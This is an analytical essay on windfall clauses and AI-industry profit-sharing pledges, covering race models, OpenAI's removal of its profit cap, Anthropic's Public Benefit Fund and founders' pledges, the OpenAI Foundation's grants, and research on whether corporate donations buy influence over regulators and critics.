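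To get firms to join, Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm makes a sacrifice alone. They then ask whether firms would sign before knowing who is ahead. In their main example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, both expect to gain from pledging the whole prize if donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. Firms accept recipients they like less when there are more competitors, capabilities are closer or enmity is higher, because the race without a clause is then more dangerous. With enough competitors, firms would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than the money donated.

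These results are proofs and calculations about a model and use no data on real firms. The finding that a full pledge brings full safety follows from the assumption that the whole prize can be divided and given away. The winner then has nothing that the losers lack, so no firm has a reason to hurry. If part of the prize is power that stays with the winner, firms still have some reason to race.

Bova and colleagues also argue that the promise is credible, because firms would not want to back out once they learned who was ahead. They show that the firms could usually still agree at that point on some clause that benefits everyone. But the leader might not want to keep the clause it had already signed. In their main example, a full pledge with a donation enmity of 0.4 gives the leader 0.6. A leader more than 0.3 ahead would get more than that with no clause, and under the model's assumptions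 the leader is that far ahead about 72% of the time. The contract would hold such a firm to its word if a court could enforce it.

### Paying the world or paying the rival

In newer models, too, a smaller prize for the winner slows the race, but the effect depends on who gets the rest. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied two players who each decide when to deploy a very powerful AI system. A player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same disaster, whoever deployed it, so the disaster cancels out of the comparison and even an enormous one does not deter either player. For the firm considering skipping a test, the 40 units of extra loss would drop out of the decision, because it expects to suffer just as much from its rival's disaster.

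Tan's remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying costs 1 unit, a disaster costs each player 100, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The share that stops the players from deploying too early is

(0.1 × 100) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.1 × 100) = 10 ÷ 21 ≈ 48%

Tan presents this as an argument for a windfall clause. But the clause O'Keefe and colleagues designed pays charities or the public, so a rival benefits only if it cares about the recipients. Under the same assumptions, a winner who gave the money to third parties would have to donate about 95% of the prize to have the same effect. Money paid to the rival has a larger effect because it makes losing less bad as well as making winning less valuable.

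*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's equations and comes closer to what they require. Under its proposal, pairs of rivals agree to share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and they check each other's compliance without a third party. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which is about countries, treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, so a deal to share benefits would amount to lowering it.

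*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how three competing AI companies would respond to a smaller prize for winning. In the starting scenario, half of the industry's eventual value goes to the winner alone, each company spends half of its computing power on making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate. If the share that goes to the winner alone falls to a quarter, the companies cut capability research to about 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

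That large improvement would take a large pledge. By Gan's definitions, the winner would have to give up two-thirds of its exclusive prize while each company kept the rest of its value. Donating the same percentage of everything would not slow anyone in this model. Companies lose only what they would otherwise have earned in a catastrophe, so the pledge would shrink the gain from winning and the loss from catastrophe in equal proportion. Brackets that apply only to extreme profits would work better, though the illustrative ones stop at 50%.

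Gan also finds that one company achieves little by slowing down alone. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow only a little and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, the chance would fall to 6%.

A pledge may also get credit for caution that a firm would have shown without it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. It studies a pattern in which the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A firm with good reasons to follow this pattern does not need a windfall clause to make it pause.

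### Investors, accountants and chief executives

All these models leave out investors, who can take their money elsewhere. A firm that has signed offers them a smaller return if it succeeds, so capital may flow to competitors that have not signed and perhaps care less about safety. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives. They suggest making the donation in shares and selling new investors a class of stock with a better claim to the windfall. But a firm could then keep selling the exempt stock and use the proceeds to buy back the old shares, until the clause applied to almost nothing. Requiring every competitor to sign before the clause takes effect would also protect signatories, but any one firm could then block the scheme by refusing.

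Managers might also hide the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues address the obvious ways of evading the pledge. The contract can cover subsidiaries, so moving profits between them would not reduce the donation. A company may pay dividends only out of what is left after its debts, and the donation would count as a debt. If the company sells its AI business to a firm that has not signed the contract, the sale price counts as profit.

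Spending is harder to police, because an AI firm can put its income into data centres for years and report little profit. One alternative is to base the donation on the company's market value, which managers can't push down without upsetting shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxing the windfall would often be more legitimate than the clause and perhaps harder to escape. But they argue that firms might accept the clause sooner, since it earns them goodwill, and that its money could be spent worldwide, while a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. The clause can't stop a government from taxing the same profits. Since it counts profit before tax, a 50% donation and a 60% tax on the same slice would together take more than all of it, unless the firm could deduct the donation. O'Keefe and colleagues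 suggest an independent body that could release a firm from its obligation when a suitable tax replaces it.

The strongest objection to the safety case is that the clause could make the race worse if the chief executive chooses who receives the money. Suppose the chief executive owns 2% of the firm in the earlier example. Without a clause, winning the 1,000-unit prize brings them 20 units. If the firm donates a quarter of the prize and the chief executive picks the causes, they keep 15 units and direct another 250. If they value each directed unit at a tenth of a unit of their own money, winning is now worth 40 units to them, twice as much as before. Their rivals also have more reason to fear losing, because the winner may spend large sums on politics they detest.

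Firms can avoid this by naming the recipients in advance, ideally with every firm naming the same ones. In their three sketches, O'Keefe and colleagues send the money automatically to a separate body. But they also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign, which would bring back part of the problem. The choice of recipients matters for any fund a company sets up, including Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

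### OpenAI's capped profit

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

A cap affects incentives differently from a percentage donation, because investors keep everything below it and nothing above it. If investors could keep at most 600 of the 1,000 units in the earlier example, skipping the safety test would gain them 30 units and lose them 40, so they would want the firm to run it. With a cap of 900, they would gain 45 and lose 40, so they would still want to skip it. A high cap therefore doesn't make a firm more careful until profits far above the cap are likely.

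OpenAI loosened the cap before abolishing it. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a comment citing a 2023 report in *The Economist* that, after a rule change, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compound, a cap of 100 times becomes about 620 times after ten years. According to the same comment, OpenAI's valuation had grown from perhaps $3 billion in 2019 to $300 billion, so the first investors might already have reached the original cap on paper. Their gain was probably less than 100-fold, because each new funding round dilutes earlier shareholders.

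OpenAI removed the profit cap when it restructured in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. All shareholders now hold conventional stock and, OpenAI says, participate "proportionally in any increase in value". The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, and Taylor says it will get more if the company reaches a certain valuation. Microsoft holds 27% (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

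OpenAI made the change to raise money on the same terms as other companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had promised $30 billion but could have cut this to $20 billion without the new structure. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) says that SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion a few days before the restructuring was complete, on the condition that it went through. This is an example of the investors' objection to the Windfall Clause, because OpenAI needed capital and a major investor would provide more if the limit were removed.

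Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how likely enormous profits are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps would have let investors take the first $2 trillion that OpenAI ever paid out. If the company pays out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but now gets $260 billion from its 26% stake. If it pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion but now gets $2.6 trillion. The two arrangements break even at about $2.7 trillion. The nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the enormous profits that a windfall clause is meant to cover, in return for a larger share of more ordinary profits.

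The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared the exchange to a mugger demanding all your money and settling for half. He argued that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Someone who thinks profits on that scale are unlikely could see the exchange as a good bargain.

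The cap was a weak commitment because the nonprofit entitled to the excess also controlled the company that would have owed it, and could trade away its claim when the company needed investors. The Windfall Clause would give the claim to an outside distributor, which would have much less reason to trade it away to help the firm raise money.

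## What do the share pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation commit anyone to do?

OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its distant and uncertain claim on excess profits for ordinary shares that have a value today. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have also promised shares. Shares can fund research or relief long before a company earns a windfall, but in the four main pledges, the people or bodies that made the promise decide when to hand them over and to whom.

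| Pledge | Amount | Who decides when to give | Who could enforce it | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, and possibly more as the company grows | Anthropic, which would own the fund | Probably nobody outside the company | Anthropic had named no recipients by late October 2026 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of each founder's equity | Each founder | Probably nobody, until a founder signs an agreement with a recipient | Unclear |
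| Anthropic's employees | Whatever shares each has pledged | Each employee | A recipient with a signed agreement | Unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience | The Foundation's board | State attorneys general, if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose | About $41 million in grants of all kinds in 2025 |

### A fund that Anthropic owns

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed publicly to list its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The company would have about 13.1 billion shares after the offering, according to an amended filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Five per cent of that is 654 million shares, worth $54 billion at the eventual offering price of $83.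 If staff options and unvested shares are also counted, the figure is about $66 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that stockholders still had to approve the plan on 26 October. It is unclear whether they have since voted. The founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general matters since the listing, so they could pass the plan by themselves if it were put to that kind of vote.

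Approval would let Anthropic put the shares into the fund, a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic would wholly own. Anthropic would therefore still control the shares. They would be a reserve for good causes, and other shareholders would lose nothing until the fund sold the shares or gave them away. Outsiders would then own more of the company, and existing shareholders' percentage stakes would shrink. The public would not gain a vote from the transfer to the fund, since Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls.

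Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, like workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some of this would be harder for a charity. American tax law also limits how much of a company a private foundation may own if the foundation's insiders control the company's votes.

But the rules that restrict a charity also protect the people it is supposed to help. A charity cannot return its assets to the donor, and an attorney general can sue if it tries. If the fund were a private foundation, it would also have to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year, or about $2.7 billion at the offering price. An LLC has no minimum payout. It also has to disclose less, as the Associated Press noted in a report summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund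 Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, chair of accounting at Ohio State University, told the agency that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise does not cover the company's other money, and Anthropic could presumably revise it. By contrast, the law forbids charities to support candidates. A stockholder might sue, claiming that the board had failed to balance the public's interests against investors', but that threat looks weak after a Delaware judge dismissed such a complaint in the MPower case.

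Giving shares also costs the company no cash, so it doesn't reduce the budget for data centres. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September. A cash pledge of $54 billion would compete with those bills and might slow the company down.

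### How fast the fund's stake would grow

The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a "set baseline", but it is not required to. Even if it always did, the wording could describe two very different schedules for adding shares.

On one reading, the steps compound, and each comes when the company's value has grown by half since the previous one. The first step is then at 1.5 times the baseline and the second at 2.25 times. At ten times the baseline, the company has passed five steps, so the fund holds 5% + 5 × 2% = 15%. On the other reading, each step is half of the original baseline, so the steps come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on. At ten times the baseline, the company has then passed 18 steps, and the fund holds 5% + 18 × 2% = 41%.

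| Company's value, as a multiple of the baseline | Fund's stake if steps compound | Fund's stake if each step is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |

Anthropic's announcement does not specify which schedule applies. The second would require more than all of the company's shares at 25 times the baseline, which is a reason to suspect that Anthropic intends the first, or a cap.

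The baseline matters nearly as much, and Anthropic did not disclose it with the plan. In October it promised to publish the valuation milestones and the fund's governance in the coming months. The last private funding round, in May, valued the company at $965 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, counting options and similar rights. If the May valuation were the baseline, Anthropic would have passed the first step before its shares began trading, and the board could already have added shares worth about $22 billion. But if only outstanding shares counted, the offering price would value the company at about $1.09 trillion, which is 13% above the May valuation and well short of the first step.

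### What the founders and staff have promised

Anthropic says that the fund and earlier pledges would commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points, and the other 15 come from the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity and from other earlier commitments, including employees'. Dario Amodei has written that the company will match shares its staff donate. The 15% pledged earlier is worth about $163 billion at the offering price and is slightly larger than Amazon's 14.6% stake.

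Anthropic's founders can give away the equity they have pledged and keep their 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the single share through which they hold that vote. This share carries no claim on profits and is separate from the pledged equity.

A charity can sometimes enforce a promise made to it, but a founder's public statement about giving to good causes in general gives no particular charity that right. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem by naming a distributor that can sue for the money. Employees who announce that they intend to donate shares can change their minds, but not once they have signed the shares over to a charity or to a fund that holds donations until the donor picks a recipient.

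Many employees could not have turned their pledges into much cash yet. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing. A charity that receives shares under such a restriction usually has to wait too. Small donations in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had broken a pledge.

### How often billionaires keep such promises

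The nearest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The promise is moral, and nobody can enforce it.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American research group, judged that eight of 22 signatories who had died (36%) had kept their promise. Among the original signatories still alive, it credited one couple, Laura and John Arnold, with keeping it. The 32 original signatories who were still billionaires had almost quadrupled their combined wealth since 2010. The organisation behind the pledge called the report misleading and its data incomplete. Living signatories can also still give the money in their wills, so they have not broken any promise.

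If Anthropic's founders and staff kept their pledges at the same rate, their 15% of the company would shrink to about 5%, and the claimed total of 20% to about 10%. This estimate is crude, partly because 22 people is a small sample. It could be too low, because someone who misses a target may still give away a great deal, and many of Anthropic's founders and early staff joined the company with philanthropy in mind. But 80% is a harder target than half, which could make the estimate too high.

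Wealthy people can also miss such a target while giving generously, because their fortunes grow faster than they give them away. Someone who gives away 5% of a fortune every year while the rest grows by 10% ends a decade about 55% richer. The founders' pledge partly avoids this problem because it covers a fraction of their equity, so a founder who has given away 80% of their shares has kept the promise whatever happens to the share price.

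Outsiders will also be able to check some of the giving. American securities rules require directors and senior officers of a listed company to report gifts of its shares within two business days, so gifts by Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, should become public. The reports won't show whether the money reaches people who need it. The Institute for Policy Studies estimated that about 80% of what the Giving Pledge's original signatories had given went to private foundations, which can hold it for decades.

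### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, and the law obliges it to use them for its charitable purpose. At the end of 2025 it held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion.

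Taylor, OpenAI's chair, announced a $25 billion commitment by the Foundation along with the restructuring in October 2025. The money is for health and curing diseases, and for technical ways to make society more resilient to AI's risks. The announcement set no deadline. The commitment is about 15% of what the Foundation held two months later, so even paying it in full would leave most of the Foundation's wealth in OpenAI.

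In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings. American private foundations must distribute about 5% a year, which for the Foundation would be $8.4 billion, roughly 200 times what it gave. The rule doesn't bind the Foundation, because it has filed its tax returns as a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum.

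The comparison for 2025 is also unfair, because the Foundation received this stake only in late October, probably too late to give away billions that year. Its plans for 2026 are a better test. According to EconoTimes, the Foundation planned in March to put $1 billion or more within a year into life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. That would be a large increase, but $1 billion is only 0.6% of its holdings at the end of 2025, or about an eighth of what the 5% rule would require. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to give away, and longer if the spending on jobs and communities does not count towards it.

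By autumn the OpenAI Foundation had announced work on public health data, weather-dependent farming, voice technology and civil society groups. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired several people to make grants but still had no chief executive in September. The press reported the 2025 grant total only in December 2026, so outsiders may wait another year to learn what the Foundation paid in 2026.

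There is a reasonable case for starting slowly. A new foundation that has to spend $8 billion in its first year will waste some of it, and it would have to sell or give away shares in a company that is not yet listed. But the Foundation could also let its wealth grow for decades while giving away only a small fraction, and an attorney general would struggle to say when the delay had become neglect.

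### Giving a stake to the government

OpenAI has also proposed sharing the gains through the state. In April 2026 it published a policy paper on a Public Wealth Fund that would invest long-term in AI companies and businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. The paper left open where the money would come from. OpenAI has separately proposed that AI firms give the US government 5% stakes. The value of the Foundation's 26% holding implies that OpenAI was worth about $540 billion at the end of 2025, so a 5% stake in the company would have been worth about $27 billion.

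Some politicians who are critical of the industry support the idea. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund in June. A proposal does not bind OpenAI until the firms sign an agreement or Congress passes a law. But if the government did receive the shares, OpenAI would no longer control them, whereas moving Anthropic's shares into its fund would not by itself take them out of Anthropic's control.

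The government would then be both a shareholder and a regulator. If officials delayed a model and this reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the government's stake would lose $2.7 billion. That loss is tiny relative to the federal budget, but it might matter to an agency or a group of citizens who had come to rely on the dividends.

### Why a pledge of shares can favour growth

The OpenAI Foundation has more to give when OpenAI grows, which gives it a reason to dislike delay. Anthropic's fund could strengthen that incentive, because growth would also increase the percentage of the company that goes to the public good. Anthropic presents this as an advantage.

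Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion, Anthropic is worth $1.4 trillion, and launching a model now instead of waiting would raise that to $1.5 trillion. Before the launch, the fund's 5% is worth $70 billion. The launch takes the company past the first step, and if the board adds the extra 2%, the fund's 7% is worth $105 billion. The fund gains $35 billion of the $100 billion increase. It would have gained $5 billion with a fixed 5%.

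This matters most for the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects, who are best placed to restrain the company. A director who shares the trustees' outlook might not care about making investors richer but might care a lot about $35 billion for displaced workers. The fund therefore gives these directors a charitable reason not to restrain the company.

Other shareholders would have less to gain from growth. If the company grew to ten times the baseline, their gain would be about 16% smaller than with no fund if the steps compounded, and 45% smaller if each step were half of the baseline. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to skip a safety test, caution was the better choice if the firm had to donate more than 20% of the prize, so only the second schedule would be large enough. Even then, the shareholders with less to gain would mostly be outside investors, who have a minority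 of the votes.

An accident that halved Anthropic's share price would cost a $54 billion fund $27 billion, so the fund's supporters have a reason to fear accidents, as investors already did. The share price reflects fines, lawsuits and lost customers, but not harm to people whom the company never has to compensate, and pledging shares doesn't change that.

A 1% rise in OpenAI's value adds $1.4 billion to the OpenAI Foundation's equity, about 34 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. The Foundation's rights to more shares depend on further growth, much as the extra steps in Anthropic's fund do. Directors who want to cure diseases can sincerely believe that helping OpenAI sell more is the best way for them to help patients.

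There is little evidence yet on whether the pledges have changed any decisions. Anthropic announced its fund less than two months ago, just before its listing. That timing fits Baron's account of private politics, in which firms make concessions when they are most exposed to pressure. It would fit equally well if Anthropic had planned the fund for years and needed to settle its ownership before selling shares to the public.

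The Foundation could weaken its financial incentive by selling shares. If it sold about 18% of its equity at the end-of-2025 valuation, it could pay for the whole $25 billion commitment and still appoint OpenAI's directors. It would miss some later gains if OpenAI kept growing, and a large sale might lower the share price. But its programmes would depend less on OpenAI's next launch, and its directors would have less to lose by delaying that launch.

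## Do donations buy influence over an AI firm, or over its critics?

Most of the money that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have promised has not yet reached recipients, but AI companies have received and made smaller donations for years. Donors to a company may hope for a say in its decisions, and the company's own gifts to charities, newsrooms or safety groups may gain it goodwill from people who would otherwise criticise it.

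### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw safety and governance work.

OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work it funded. It thought that AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that if so, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on making AI systems behave as intended,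 study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

The board seat gave Karnofsky information and a vote. After Elon Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky and three of its founders as directors, and the founders could outvote him on anything.

At first, the money also gave the donor some leverage. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so the grant's $10 million a year was a large part of its budget. But in 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, 33 times the whole grant. If resource dependence theory is right, the donor would have had much less influence after that, although Karnofsky's vote still counted as much as before.

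Some critics thought the influence ran the other way. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its cash. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Having a respected safety funder vouch for it could help OpenAI recruit researchers who worried about AI. Hoffman assumes that the sum meant little to OpenAI, which is doubtful given its budget at the time, but OpenAI may well have wanted both the money and the endorsement.

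Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties allowed readers to discount the donor's enthusiasm, but it could not make a director more willing to oppose his friends.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff launched Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and later voted to dismiss Sam Altman, so the grant may have affected OpenAI even after the donor no longer held a seat.

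Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether its involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI become a force for safety. Karnofsky has since defended the grant as a chance to help with governance at a crucial early stage, while accepting that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare. There seems to be no public account of a decision that OpenAI made differently because he was on its board. Board discussions are confidential, so the lack of such an account is only weak evidence that he changed nothing.

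Critics of the grant say that it sped OpenAI up. Its defenders reply that OpenAI already had wealthy backers and, without the grant, would have raised its next round sooner. If they are right, the donor paid for a seat and did little harm to safety, but threatening to withhold the money would also have had limited effect.

### What early investors obtained

People who worry about AI have also bought shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, and Moskovitz took part. Investors can bargain for things that donors rarely get, such as a veto over the sale of the company, but neither man has publicly reported obtaining any safety conditions.

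DeepMind's early investors lost their votes in 2014, when Google bought the company. The founders, not the investors, reportedly got Google to promise an ethics board. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 and received non-voting shares. Open Philanthropy had obtained a quarter of the votes on OpenAI's board for $30 million, so what a backer gets depends at least as much on the terms of the deal as on the amount.

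Some early investors in Anthropic may be able to enforce the terms of its trust, since certain long-standing groups of shareholders have that right. To slow the company down this way, they would have to bring a lawsuit that could lower the value of their own shares.

### What companies gain from giving

Economists have studied gifts by companies much more systematically, though mostly in older industries. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) combined the tax returns of large American companies' charitable foundations with records of congressional committee seats and the issues the companies lobbied on. Because committee seats change hands, the economists could check whether a foundation's gifts to a district rose when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company, such as the financial services committee for a bank that lobbies on card fees.

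The gifts did rise. They also fell when a junior successor replaced a legislator who had left Congress, and then recovered. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a comparable charity without one.

To estimate how much giving is political, Bertrand and her co-authors assumed that companies' campaign contributions are entirely political. When the overlap between a company's lobbying and a legislator's committees grew by 10%, campaign contributions grew by about 6.4% and charitable gifts by 0.4%. The estimated political share of corporate charity is the ratio of the two responses:

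0.040 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

A political share of 6.3% would be $1.13 billion of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014, or 2.5 times what corporate political committees gave to candidates in a year. The estimate depends on a strong assumption, that a legislator's committee seat makes charitable and campaign gifts more useful to the same degree. If the seat raises the usefulness of campaign gifts twice as much, the political share doubles to 12.6%. Even then, most corporate giving shows no political motive under this method.

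*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same group, deals more closely with influence over critics. American agencies must accept public comments before they finalise a rule, and they tend to trust a charity's comment because the charity has no profit at stake. Between 2003 and 2016, a charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after the company's foundation gave it money. For example, a 5% chance of commenting would rise to about 9%. The comparison follows the same company and charity over time, so a permanent shared interest can't explain the result.

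The charities' comments were also more similar to their donors' comments than other charities' were, especially in the year after a gift. When a company's recent grantee also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

Companies may be buying opinions, or paying charities that already agree with them to speak up. The timing favours the first explanation, since a charity's comments were closer to the donor's after a gift than at other times, but a company might also choose to give when its interests and the charity's coincide. In either case, regulators who don't know about the gift will mistake a subsidised comment for an independent one.

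Some individual cases look worse than the averages. Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, whose statements on soft drinks went from calling them "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". But recipients can push back. After utility companies funded local chapters of the civil rights group NAACP and asked for their support on energy rules, the NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing the practice.

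These data end in 2016, before AI companies donated much, so they don't show how charities funded by AI companies behave. A researcher could run a similar test by comparing how funded charities and rejected applicants comment on AI rules, before and after the grants. OpenAI's foundation publishes the names of its grantees, but the researcher would need its help to identify the rejected applicants.

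### Forgiveness after an accident, and the effect on staff

A company with a generous reputation may also get more forgiveness when something goes wrong. Paul Godfrey and two other management researchers tested this in 2009 with an event study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against American firms. Share prices fell less at firms with a record of activities benefiting society at large. Programmes aimed at customers and suppliers did not have this effect.

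Goodwill from donations can make a firm less careful by reducing the losses it expects from misconduct. Suppose that skipping a safety test would gain a company 50 units and cost it 55 in expected fines and lost business, so it runs the test. If goodwill cut the expected cost by a tenth, to 49.5, the company would skip the test.

Giving can also affect how employees behave. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni employed more than 1,500 workers for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and introduced social spending for some of them. The number who shirked their main duties rose by 24%. This fits moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to misbehave elsewhere.

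The misbehaviour in that experiment hurt the employer, and the workers had no long career at the firm to lose. Their situation was very different from that of an AI engineer who skims a safety report because the company's success will pay for medical research. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a company's generosity as evidence that its staff are careful.

In another experiment, however, a social mission improved the work. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, List, Daniel Hedblom and Brent Hickman set up a firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 people. Advertising the work as socially oriented attracted more productive employees who did better work. The two results are compatible, because a social mission can attract better workers and also make a given worker feel entitled to slack. A pledge that Anthropic made before most of its staff joined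 could have had the first effect, but a fund announced in October 2026 came too late to influence who was already there.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic give to nonprofits

The OpenAI Foundation has put $50 million into each of two rounds of its People-First AI Fund. The second round, described in the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), funds 163 American nonprofits, including legal aid offices, arts groups and local newsrooms. The grants average about $307,000 and are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

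Those terms remove the crudest form of influence, since a newsroom that investigates OpenAI breaks no condition of its grant. But the newsroom may still wonder whether investigating OpenAI will hurt its chances of funding in the third round.

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, is wary of OpenAI's donations to newsrooms but does not tell them to refuse the money. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, counts $25 million in cash from OpenAI to American newsrooms over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google gave. Much of it came through two intermediaries that Tofel has occasionally advised. He thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees the money as marketing, and perhaps as a way to weaken demands for regulation or taxes. News publishers are fighting AI companies in court over the use of their articles,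 so some recipients are taking money from a legal opponent.

Tofel asks newsrooms to tell readers which AI company paid for a project, even if the money came through an intermediary, and to spend more on scrutinising AI companies as they accept more money from them. Disclosure costs little and would help with the problem Bertrand and her co-authors found, that the audience doesn't know about the gift. Extra scrutiny costs much more, and a newsroom that spent its whole $300,000 on AI tools would have to find the reporters' salaries elsewhere.

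Anthropic has chosen a programme more closely tied to its own product. Claude Corps, launched in June 2026 with $150 million, trains 1,000 fellows early in their careers to use Claude and places them with nonprofits for a year. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), the company leads the overall strategy, while CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science, employs the fellows. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that at least 400 hosts will also get $10,000 and free use of Claude.

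With 400 hosts, the cash grants come to $4 million, less than 3% of the budget. A $10,000 grant is unlikely to stop a charity from criticising Anthropic. But a charity whose fellow has rebuilt its records around Claude may depend on Anthropic after the free use ends, since it would have to pay for Claude or rebuild the records again.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, the research group that assessed the Giving Pledge, told Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She wants the public, not the companies, to decide what AI firms owe. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control" in response to its share pledge (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

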